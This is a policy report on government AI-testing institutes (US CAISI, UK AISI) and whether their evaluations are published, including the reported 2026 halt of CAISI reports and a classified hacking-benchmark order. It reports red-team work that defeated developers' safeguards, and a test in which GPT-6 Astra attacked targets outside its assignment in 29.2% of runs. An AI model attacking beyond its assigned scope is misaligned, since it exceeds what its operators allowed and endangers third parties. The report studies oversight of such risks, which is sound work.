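A secret government benchmark can have the same faults, and fewer people can notice them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified wasn't fully independent because OpenAI helped create the benchmark, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reviews it and rates it "Flawed". CAISI still used the benchmark for GLM-5.2 in July 2026, with a note about prompts, tools and token budgets but not about contamination or faulty tests. Readers can allow for those problems because others have published them, but they can't do so for PortBench.

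This is a reason to let outsiders inspect secret tasks, which can be done without publishing them online. A few reviewers could read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also suggests protecting published tasks with a password and marking them with canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for when they clean their training data. Canary strings work only if developers look for them.

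### Developers share access in confidence

Both institutes depend on voluntary access, which can be extensive. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse and the private reasoning of the models that monitor users. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it supplied the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from the classifiers that detect and block harmful requests and answers.

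UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that non-public tools and details of safeguards helped its testing. A company that expected to see this material in a public report would probably stop sharing it. The testers would then find fewer flaws, and customers would be less safe. US law lets the government refuse requests for certain confidential business information and for national-security information, according to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Freedom of Information Act* page. These exemptions are not in themselves a reason to keep a particular test result secret.

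Confidentiality is most needed for what a company hands over, such as designs, internal rules and release plans. It is less needed for what testers learn about a product already on sale. The institutes kept working with both companies after the two joint reports of 2024, but that doesn't show how a company would react to a report it strongly disliked. An agency that downloads an open-weight model itself usually owes the developer no confidentiality.

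Hiding model names protects companies but makes a report much less useful. When the British institute published its first results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) points out that readers didn't know which models they were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Such a report can show that a problem is common among leading models, but researchers can't compare its scores with anyone else's or ask the right company for an explanation.

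### Some tests rest on classified knowledge

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test for national-security risks, because the tests require "very sensitive knowledge". A question about weapons can reveal a secret even without the answer. Marking a model's answer as correct might confirm a detail that an enemy had only guessed. A list of test topics could show which threats a government knows about and which it has missed.

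Governments may also want to keep an advantage. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess AI hacking ability, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office. Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that knowing early what models can do may be strategically valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence. According to the column, critics reply that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret. That comparison is a good argument for publishing standards and results, but a poor one for publishing the questions in a weapons test, which, unlike the details of a crash test, could help someone build a weapon.

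Work on nuclear safeguards suggests that some products of secret knowledge can be shared. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, on a classifier to help stop people misusing its models for nuclear purposes. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it already uses the classifier on real conversations and will share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers can build their own. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, it credits the result to the government's knowledge of the subject and its own technical skill.

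The example is limited because a classifier is a safeguard, not a test result, and Anthropic's statement that it works well is an early judgement by the company that built it. But the partners did separate a classifier that other companies could use from the knowledge behind it, and a government could likewise try to release a test score without the knowledge behind it.

### What each part of a report gives away

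The table divides a report into six parts. Its ratings are judgements based on the four reasons.

| Part | Strong reasons to withhold it | Weaker or occasional reasons | What researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | usually none | confidence, before a model's release; help to attackers, for some open-weight models | comparisons between models and checks on developers' claims |
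| Task description | usually none | classified knowledge, if the topic itself is secret | the meaning of the score |
| Full task | lost test value; classified knowledge, for weapons questions | help to attackers | the chance to find broken tests or repeat the evaluation |
| Transcript | help to attackers, if an attack succeeds; lost test value | confidence, if it shows a closed model's private reasoning | evidence of cheating, refusals and technical faults |
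| Elicitation method | help to attackers, if it includes ways round safeguards; confidence, if it uses a company's internal tools | lost test value | a way to judge whether the score is too low |
| Unpatched flaw | help to attackers; confidence | classified knowledge | little, if the details follow after repair |

Even a short description of a test can help readers interpret its score. CAISI says that its private biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Without that description, a reader might think that a model with a high score could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI doesn't give example questions or say how many there were. For its hacking requests, where the danger is lower, it gives the number and the general topics.

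Transcripts are harder to release because they usually contain the task and the model's method, and sometimes a working answer. Without them, readers have to trust the agency's own checks for cheating and technical faults.

The elicitation method has two parts that differ in how much they could help attackers. Token budgets, turn limits and the number of attempts are almost no help, while a prompt that defeats a safeguard may be exactly what they need. CAISI published its budgets for GLM-5.2, including a limit of 300 model messages per ExploitBench task. The joint report on Kimi K3, published six days later, gave no such limit. None of the four reasons explains that omission, since CAISI had just published the same kind of detail for another model.

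The table suggests that governments have strong reasons to withhold tasks, working attacks and unrepaired flaws, but weak reasons to withhold scores and general descriptions. If so, an agency could rarely justify withholding a whole report. The 2026 halt applied to all of CAISI's model assessments while officials put the June executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

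The case for withholding results also depends on the model. It weakens with time if the developer can repair the flaw. Even publishing a score may be risky when anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it.

### Publishing after repair

Security researchers' standard way to handle flaws is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the developer time to repair it and then publishes. AI companies also do this when they find flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software.

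CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent followed a similar order:

1. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, so that the team could learn how the product worked.
2. OpenAI published OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July 2025, and CAISI went on to test the released product.
3. CAISI turned two flaws into an attack that worked about half the time.
4. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.
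5. OpenAI described the flaws publicly on 12 September.

OpenAI says the work took place in July, so the public probably learned about the flaws six to eight weeks after the repair. The company explained what an attacker could have done and how often the attack worked, but not how to carry it out. Because the flaws had already been fixed, publication could help other developers look for similar problems without giving attackers a way into the product.

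A one-day repair may be unusually fast. Radware, a private security firm, reported a different flaw in an OpenAI product on 18 June 2025, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*. By early August, about seven weeks later, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, and it marked the case as resolved on 3 September. Two cases can't show whether companies fix flaws faster when a government reports them. One flaw may have been harder to fix than the other, and CAISI was already working with OpenAI's staff, while Radware reported through an outside platform.

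UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer, and there was no single date when the problems were fixed. From May 2025, the institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute tested again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. OpenAI says the institute judged the safeguards to be substantially stronger as a result. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

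Anthropic also published its account on 12 September. Both institutes had tested several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, on models that included Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the flaws. In response to another, it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of problem rather than a single attack. It was still using a more recent finding to improve its safeguards when it published. The account shows that Anthropic acted on the reports, but it gives no repair times. It also shows that a company may consider it safe to publish a general description of a flaw before finishing the repair.

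In all these cases, the developers wrote the detailed accounts. UK AISI published a short note referring readers to the two companies' posts. The companies could therefore choose which flaws to mention and how to describe the repairs, and neither said how many reports remained unresolved. An agency could add a count of flaws found, repaired and still open, which would give attackers very little help.

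Waiting to publish until a weakness is fixed also works less well when several products share it. An attack that no longer works on Anthropic's classifiers might still work on another company's. An agency would have to warn every affected developer before publishing details, and it might not know all of them.

### When a score alone helps an attacker

Waiting to publish until a flaw is fixed can't solve the problem for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The findings that CAISI and UK AISI published on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 include no attacks, but an attacker could still learn from them which open-weight models are best at hacking, whether they refuse malicious requests and roughly what some of them cost to run. Some of this information was new, as CAISI notes that Z.ai hadn't published any hacking or safeguard scores for GLM-5.2.

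How much this helps depends on which model the attacker would have used otherwise. An attacker who switched from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 would get a moderately better hacking model, and one who had planned to use a much weaker model would gain more. But Z.ai had already advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, ExploitBench is public, and a skilled attacker could try several models. For well-known models, the reports probably save attackers some time without giving them an ability they couldn't have found themselves.

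Defenders gain more from these reports than attackers do. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, and defenders can use that time to prepare. Most companies and hospitals can't test AI models themselves, and a private warning to all of them wouldn't stay private for long. If governments kept the scores secret, determined attackers would still learn which models worked, and many defenders wouldn't know how much time they had.

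The timing also limited the harm. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished it and a month after the model's weights became public. Defenders had a few days' warning about Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights.

An agency could publish a model's score without naming the model. Defenders would still learn how capable open-weight models had become, which is most of what they need. Withholding Kimi K3's name would have offered little protection, because only a few models could plausibly have been the best and attackers could have tried them all. Researchers would also have been unable to check the result.

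The case for secrecy is much stronger for a model few people have heard of. Suppose an agency found that an obscure open-weight model was unexpectedly good at helping people make biological weapons. Few attackers would have thought to try it, and a report giving its name and score would point them to it. Defenders would need vaccines and treatments, which take far longer to develop than a software update. The agency would have good reason to withhold the model's name, and perhaps its score.

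The risk from a ranking can also fade. UK AISI at first kept its results on 2025's open-weight models internal, and in July 2026 it published only their overall lag. It gave no reason for the delay, but by then better open-weight models were available, so a ranking of the old ones would have been of little use to an attacker.

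## The 2026 halt to US public reports and its effects

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The article, which the Hindustan Times also carried, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials but doesn't name its sources for the instruction. The sources said CAISI had to stop while the government implemented an executive order that President Trump had signed the week before. CAISI published two more model assessments in July. The halt was therefore incomplete, and judging what researchers lost because of it requires knowing what it covered.

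### Events before the halt

In April, CAISI lost its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had held the post for four days, according to Transformer. The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House asked him to resign, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News says he was fired. The Journal also reports that some officials, whom it does not name, thought the move came from the administration's feud with Anthropic. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. None of these accounts includes an explanation from the White House. Chris Fall replaced Burns as director.

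On 5 May, NIST announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement disappeared later that month. The Journal's sources say that White House officials told CAISI to remove it while the executive order was being completed. NIST's website provides some evidence of the removal. On 4 June, the newest item on its list of CAISI news was the 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 5 May announcement was missing. The list doesn't show who ordered the removal or why. Removing an announcement doesn't cancel an agreement, and none of the three companies is reported to have withdrawn.

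The Journal's article on the halt describes a struggle over who should test AI models. Some officials were upset that Cairncross was gaining influence and thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo that the White House published the same week as the order mentions security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI. The halt may therefore have been more about which part of the government would be in charge than about protecting dangerous details.

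### How good the evidence for the halt is

Most later accounts of the halt rely on the Journal's article, so they don't independently confirm it. Gizmodo summarised the article and asked the White House and CAISI for comment, but neither replied immediately. Senator Ted Budd cited it when he wrote to the White House in June, and Representative Ro Khanna cited both the article and Transformer in August. Transformer states as fact that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, but doesn't give a basis for the claim.

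A separate Associated Press story of 8 November says, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". It doesn't mention the June instruction or the two July assessments.

The instruction probably existed. The Journal had more than one source, the White House did not deny it in its statement to the paper, and the missing announcement is consistent with it. But none of these accounts quotes a written order, so it isn't known whether the halt applied to every model, whether officials could make exceptions, or what would end it.

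### What CAISI published after 9 June

NIST's website and the trade press show four relevant publications since the halt:

| Published | Subject | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | CAISI model assessment |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | joint model assessment with UK AISI |
| Autumn 2026 | incidents during AI training and evaluation | guidance from CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
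| Autumn 2026 | managing AI incidents in general | NIST report on a workshop |

The assessment of GLM-5.2 was a full report with methods, scores and error margins. Its cover is dated 8 July, the day NIST says CAISI completed the work. But the report gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", the day of publication, so someone was still editing it nine days after the cover date. The late edit is consistent with either a review by officials outside CAISI or an ordinary last check before release.

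There are several ways to reconcile the two July assessments with the halt:

- The halt may have applied only to American models, or only to models that companies had shared before release. Both July reports were about Chinese models, and neither depended on an agreement with the developer. The Journal's article mentions no such limit, however.
- Officials may have approved reports one at a time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI adviser David Sacks both made use of the Kimi K3 result, so the administration had something to gain from releasing it.
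- The halt may have ended by mid-July. In that case it is odd that Khanna was still asking about it in August and that the Associated Press found no publishing in November.
- For Kimi K3 alone, the British partner may have made a difference, since UK AISI could have published its own results anyway.

The first two explanations seem most likely, and both could be true. A new CAISI report on an American model would be good evidence that the halt had ended. The lack of one shows little, because even before the halt CAISI hadn't published such a report since 2024.

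NIST's web pages showed no further model assessments by late November, and no sign that regular reporting had resumed. On 15 November, the joint report on Kimi K3 was still the latest one on NIST's list of AI news, though that list is incomplete, as it omits the GLM-5.2 report. On 24 November, the centre's own page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news.

Four months without a report is not unusual for CAISI, though. It published three model reports between June 2025, when it took that name, and the halt a year later, about one every four months. Between 9 June and 24 November it published two, and the earlier pace would have produced one or two. If reports appeared at random at that pace, about 37% of four-month periods would have no report, even without any instruction from the White House. This estimate is rough, because CAISI's reports tend to follow the launch of a strong Chinese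 model. Still, if nobody had reported a halt, the gap on NIST's website would be weak evidence of one.

The guidance on incidents also shows that the Associated Press's account was too broad. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent acts without instruction and bypasses its operator's controls. They include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the workshop report draws on a meeting with more than 400 participants and sets out plans to update NIST's general advice on incidents. Both documents may be useful to safety researchers, but neither contains a score for any model.

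### Testing that continued inside the government

The Journal's sources said in June that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer much the same in July. The limited published evidence is consistent with these accounts. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 a month after the reported halt. According to ExecutiveGov, the autumn guidance also draws on the centre's experience of running secure tests of advanced models and their safeguards, although some of that experience may predate the halt.

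None of this shows which American models CAISI has tested since June. Transformer cautiously reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline.

### Leadership and the link to the White House

Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as director. Khanna's letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) cites an Axios report of 20 July on the resignation. His departure, or at least the news of it, therefore came between the releases of the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports. Khanna first writes that Fall resigned, but later, in his questions, says that public reporting shows the White House "ousted" both Burns and Fall. The Associated Press describes a resignation, and Khanna's letter gives no evidence that Fall was ousted.

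NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI. Khanna expected a nomination for the permanent post to take several more weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

The Associated Press also reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. CNA had reported in October that officials from the agency were to move to the White House, but moving there is different from reporting informally to an office there. NIST's website continued to present the centre as part of NIST.

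Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Both are predictions, and the story gives no example of a finding that the White House changed.

### How the White House and OpenAI responded

The White House has not publicly confirmed or denied the halt. In June its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work. In November the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and to his new Super Intelligence Force.

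Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force coordinates federal work on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. The Associated Press doesn't say that CAISI's staff report to the force.

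OpenAI supported CAISI, though not quite as a protest against the halt. In a policy blueprint released a week before the Journal's article, the company called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had good relationships with leading companies. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI and other companies also talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power.

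The companies had a practical reason to do so. Analysts told the Journal that the new process could affect release plans if companies feared security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. A developer might well prefer a civilian tester it already knew. None of these accounts says that OpenAI asked for CAISI's reports to resume, and a company could want a strong CAISI but still want its findings kept private.

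Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. That concern leaves open whether the results should be public.

### How Congress responded

On 26 June, 17 days after the Journal's article, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked that CAISI continue its mission and that the administration allow publication where possible. He didn't object to the classified testing of hacking ability that the executive order had set up. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

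Budd argued that private testers and AI companies learn from CAISI's work, and that more of it would help the people who develop models and benchmarks. He didn't name a researcher or project that the halt had harmed.

Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked for the specific justification for the departures of the two directors, the removal of the testing agreements from the website, and the decision to block CAISI's model assessments. Much of his letter concerns the missing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

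The same letter quotes the July assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI published while it was supposedly blocked from doing so. Khanna doesn't discuss this apparent contradiction. A partial block would explain it, but then it would have been better to ask which assessments officials had blocked.

The Associated Press writes that Congress "started asking" in August why the reports had stopped. That fits Khanna's letter, but Budd had raised the matter seven weeks earlier. The difference may be one of wording, since Budd made a request and Khanna demanded an explanation. The earlier date matters because it shows that a senator from the president's own party objected within weeks.

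### What outsiders lost

CAISI published two model reports between the halt and late November. At its earlier pace it would have published one or two, so the number of reports was no lower than expected. Outsiders may still have lost a particular kind of result.

The GLM-5.2 report gives an idea of its value. To put the Chinese model in context, CAISI included scores for three American models, which it had tested with their system-level safeguards disabled. Among them was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which most outsiders couldn't use. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

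| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking tasks) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 |

Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored about 5 points higher on the other hacking test, but each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the difference could be chance. The two models were also close on PortBench. These results suggest that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in turning a known flaw into an attack, rather than in coding generally.

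An ordinary outside researcher couldn't have produced this table, because it required access to a restricted model, the developers' help in turning off filters, and a private benchmark. The scores may still understate the models' ability, because CAISI left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models.

CAISI published this table five weeks after the halt, so the instruction didn't immediately stop the release of such data. If no more reports follow, outsiders won't get the same comparison for later models. They may also wait longer for the detailed description of PortBench that CAISI had planned. The July report describes that benchmark in two sentences and calls it non-public.

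The halt also makes it harder to judge the government's own decisions. According to Transformer, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI has published no assessment of these models, so outsiders can't check whether the test results supported the restrictions, or whether officials considered the results at all. Transformer thinks the tests had little influence on what happened to Anthropic's models, which a public report could have at least partly confirmed or refuted.

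The halt does not fully explain this gap. CAISI hadn't published a report on an American model for about 18 months before June, so the halt didn't end an established practice. It made reports on Mythos and GPT-5.6 less likely, but CAISI might not have published them anyway.

### Thin evidence of harm to research

There is very little direct evidence that the halt damaged anyone's research. Neither the press reports nor the letters from Congress describe a study that researchers abandoned, delayed or got wrong because a CAISI report was missing. In the Associated Press story, critics of the changes were mostly worried about independence and accountability. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, for example, gave a good reason to publish when he argued that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public.

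Researchers' use of earlier reports also suggests that the halt's effect is modest, since the best-documented uses, such as Epoch AI's hacking index, draw on UK AISI's results and not on CAISI's.

Some harm would be hard to detect, because researchers can't say how a result they never saw would have changed a study, and they seldom write papers about projects they didn't start. Only about six months had passed by December, and research can take a year to reach print. The lack of evidence is a reason to be cautious about claims of serious damage, but it doesn't prove there was none.

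### How far UK AISI filled the gap

CAISI and UK AISI both published hacking results for GLM-5.2 in July. They used different sets of short tasks, and both found that its hacking skills matched those of closed models from February 2026. A reader with only the British result would have reached the same conclusion about these skills.

The British study couldn't replace the rest of CAISI's report because it didn't cover mathematics, science, the handling of sensitive biology questions, or resistance to hidden instructions in emails and documents. UK AISI did supply a result from a cyber range, which CAISI's report lacked.

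UK AISI continued to publish during the months when CAISI did not. A report in August covered 122 test runs with live internet access. Such runs can reveal behaviour that a sealed test environment would prevent, but they are harder to control.

In September, UK AISI reported on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking requests. The model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

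This government test found a problem in an unreleased American model and compared it with an earlier model, which is the kind of finding outsiders would most want from CAISI. The percentages come from a simulation with some protections removed, so they don't show how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. But because they are public, researchers can start to investigate why the rate rose.

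Relying on UK AISI is risky because American companies give it access voluntarily and it has no duty to tell the American public what it finds. If the companies ended that access or the British government stopped publishing, the US government would not have to fill the gap. The US and UK institutes can check each other's results only while both publish.

### System cards and private evaluators

After June, developers could in principle still have described CAISI's findings in their system cards, because the reported instruction concerned CAISI's own assessments. Transformer observed that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities from UK AISI but none from CAISI, which suggests that developers didn't do this.

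However, this observation is poor evidence about the halt. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in the same week as the Journal's article. The company had probably written most of its card for that release before the halt became known, and perhaps before officials ordered it. If the card doesn't mention CAISI, the cause probably predates the halt.

Private evaluators can replace some of CAISI's work, especially on open-weight models. For closed models, they depend on the developer for access, as any outside evaluator does. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can restrict those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators.

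A government can apply the same tests to every company, while private results are harder to combine. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a test of the final result would miss. Two firms could therefore test the same agent and disagree just because only one of them read the full record of its actions.

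The table sets out how much of CAISI's work others can replace. The judgements in its last column follow from the evidence above.

| What CAISI's reports provided | Best substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| hacking ability of Chinese open-weight models | UK AISI | little |
| general ability of the same models | private evaluators and public leaderboards | scores on CAISI's secret tasks |
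| safeguards of downloadable models | any skilled outside team | a regular series with the same method |
| American models with filters turned off | UK AISI and system cards | one set of tests across companies and subjects |
| the US government's own view of a model's risk | none | nearly everything |

### The vulnerability database as a comparison

NIST has cut back a public service before, and the effects were easier to see. Its National Vulnerability Database lists known software security flaws. For each flaw, NIST's analysts used to add a severity score, the type of weakness and the products affected. Security tools use this information to find which of a company's computers need fixing.

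In February 2024, NIST sharply slowed this analysis. New flaws still appeared in the database, but most lacked the added details. In May 2024, the security company VulnCheck found that more than 90% of the flaws added since the slowdown hadn't been analysed, including about half of those that attackers were known to be exploiting. Tools that relied on NIST's product lists could miss an affected program, and security teams had to look up the details elsewhere or work them out themselves.

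CISA began publishing its own analysis of new flaws that May, and private companies offered competing databases. NIST also hired a contractor to help. It later caught up on the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, but missed its target of clearing the whole backlog by the end of September 2024. The missing analysis was therefore replaced only slowly and in part, even though the raw information was public and many organisations had a strong commercial reason to do the work.

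That experience suggests that users of CAISI's reports would also turn to several partial substitutes, duplicating some work and getting less consistent results. But the comparison is limited, because companies' software used the database every day, while people read CAISI's reports a few times a year. Within days, a missing severity score could leave a hospital's server unpatched, whereas a missing model assessment is more likely to leave a researcher with an older number or a less certain estimate.

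The causes also differed, because NIST had more software flaws to analyse than it could manage, which money and staff could help with, while the AI reports stopped because of an instruction not to publish, which more money wouldn't lift. Outsiders could also analyse software flaws without NIST's permission. They can test open-weight models without permission too, but not an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

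NIST was also more open about the database. It announced the delays on its website and marked each unfinished entry as awaiting analysis, so users could count what was missing and decide which flaws to investigate themselves. CAISI has no public list of finished but unpublished evaluations. A researcher who finds no report on GPT-5.6 can't tell whether CAISI never tested the model, tested it and found nothing, or found something that officials decided to withhold.

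## How national-security testing works without public reports

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing US agencies to test advanced AI models with classified benchmarks. News broke a week later that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. The order is public, but the administration hasn't released the tests, their results, or the framework for how companies take part. The available evidence is the order's text, a list the government produced in a lawsuit of the records it withheld, and accounts from unnamed people who knew about White House meetings.

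### What the order sets up

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes three departments jointly responsible: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, to do two jobs:

- build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good models are at hacking, and set the threshold at which one becomes a covered frontier model
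- design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next

Other offices advise. Their roles differ between the design of the process and the decision about coverage:

| Office | Designing the tests and framework | Deciding on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | joint lead | no stated role |
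| NSA | joint lead | its director decides |
| CISA | joint lead | its director advises |
| National Cyber Director | advises | advises |
| President's science adviser | advises | advises |
| NIST | its director advises | no stated role |

The order doesn't mention CAISI, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out ten days later. NIST's director could still bring CAISI's experience to the process. Another section of the order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, which may explain why the Treasury is first on the list. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate their searches for flaws and distribute repairs through the clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Findings from the classified tests could go into it, but no public document shows that they do.

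The order doesn't make entirely clear what the NSA director decides. It describes setting the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Since developers can ask about a particular model, someone has to decide case by case, most likely the director.

The order's benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model wouldn't cross the threshold by being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

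The review can also take longer than many descriptions suggest. Under the order, the government's access of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", rather than at public release, which is how Axios describes it. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else does, so a developer could wait well over 30 days between giving the government a model and selling it.

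The three lead departments are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". They presumably decide what is appropriate, because the order names nobody else to do so. It sets no criteria or deadline for sharing, and it doesn't specify whether "researchers" includes people outside government or only those with a security clearance. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue to obtain its own model's assessment.

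### One model's path through the review

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model that is very good at hacking. The table follows that model through the review. "Documented" means a government document describes the step, and "reported" means the information comes from press reports, which mostly cite unnamed sources.

| Step | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | the developer can ask whether the model is covered | only closed models qualify | which companies have asked |
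| Access | the government can have the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners | the model sits in a secure environment that logs all access | whether the safeguards are off |
| Testing | agencies use classified hacking benchmarks | officials from several parts of the administration review the model | tasks, computing budgets and number of attempts |
| Threshold decision | the NSA director decides, with advice | the framework has no clear definition of a state-of-the-art model | the threshold and its margin of error |
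| Feedback to the developer | agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | nothing | whether any developer has seen one |
| Advice to officials | nothing | no single office runs the review | who makes a recommendation, and how much the test results count |
| Release or restriction | the government tells developers which partners it has cleared | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted customers | what happens after a worrying result |

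Most of the reported details come from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on several people briefed on the White House meetings. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the records, summarises the same coverage in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), so the filing isn't a second source for those details.

The order provides for early access to models already covered, but the NSA can't tell whether a model is covered without testing it or relying on the developer's own scores. Either the agencies get some access before the 30 days begin, or the decision about whether a model is covered rests partly on what the developer tells them.

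According to the reports, company employees would have restricted access to the model during the review. The restriction might prevent leaks and stop the company from changing the model during a test. It would also make fixes slower than in UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, where OpenAI made changes between rounds of testing.

The secret review excludes open models and covers closed ones, which are mostly American. Since 2025, CAISI has published reports only on Chinese models, all of them open-weight or, in Kimi K3's case, about to be. If both practices continue, the US government will test the models that people in the United States use most but publish no reports on them. However, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they might extend the review to open models.

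In October the government disclosed that it held 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. It took the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national-security purposes, so the developers seem to have supplied the candidates and the government to have approved some or all of them. The earliest record dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were choosing partners while the rules were still being written.

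The 25 June record may concern GPT-5.6, but the government's list doesn't name the models. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes that decision to pressure from the administration.

### A finished framework that few people have read

The government's list dates the framework to 31 July, one day before the deadline, and gives its length as seven pages. An unnamed official told reporters on 3 August that it was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

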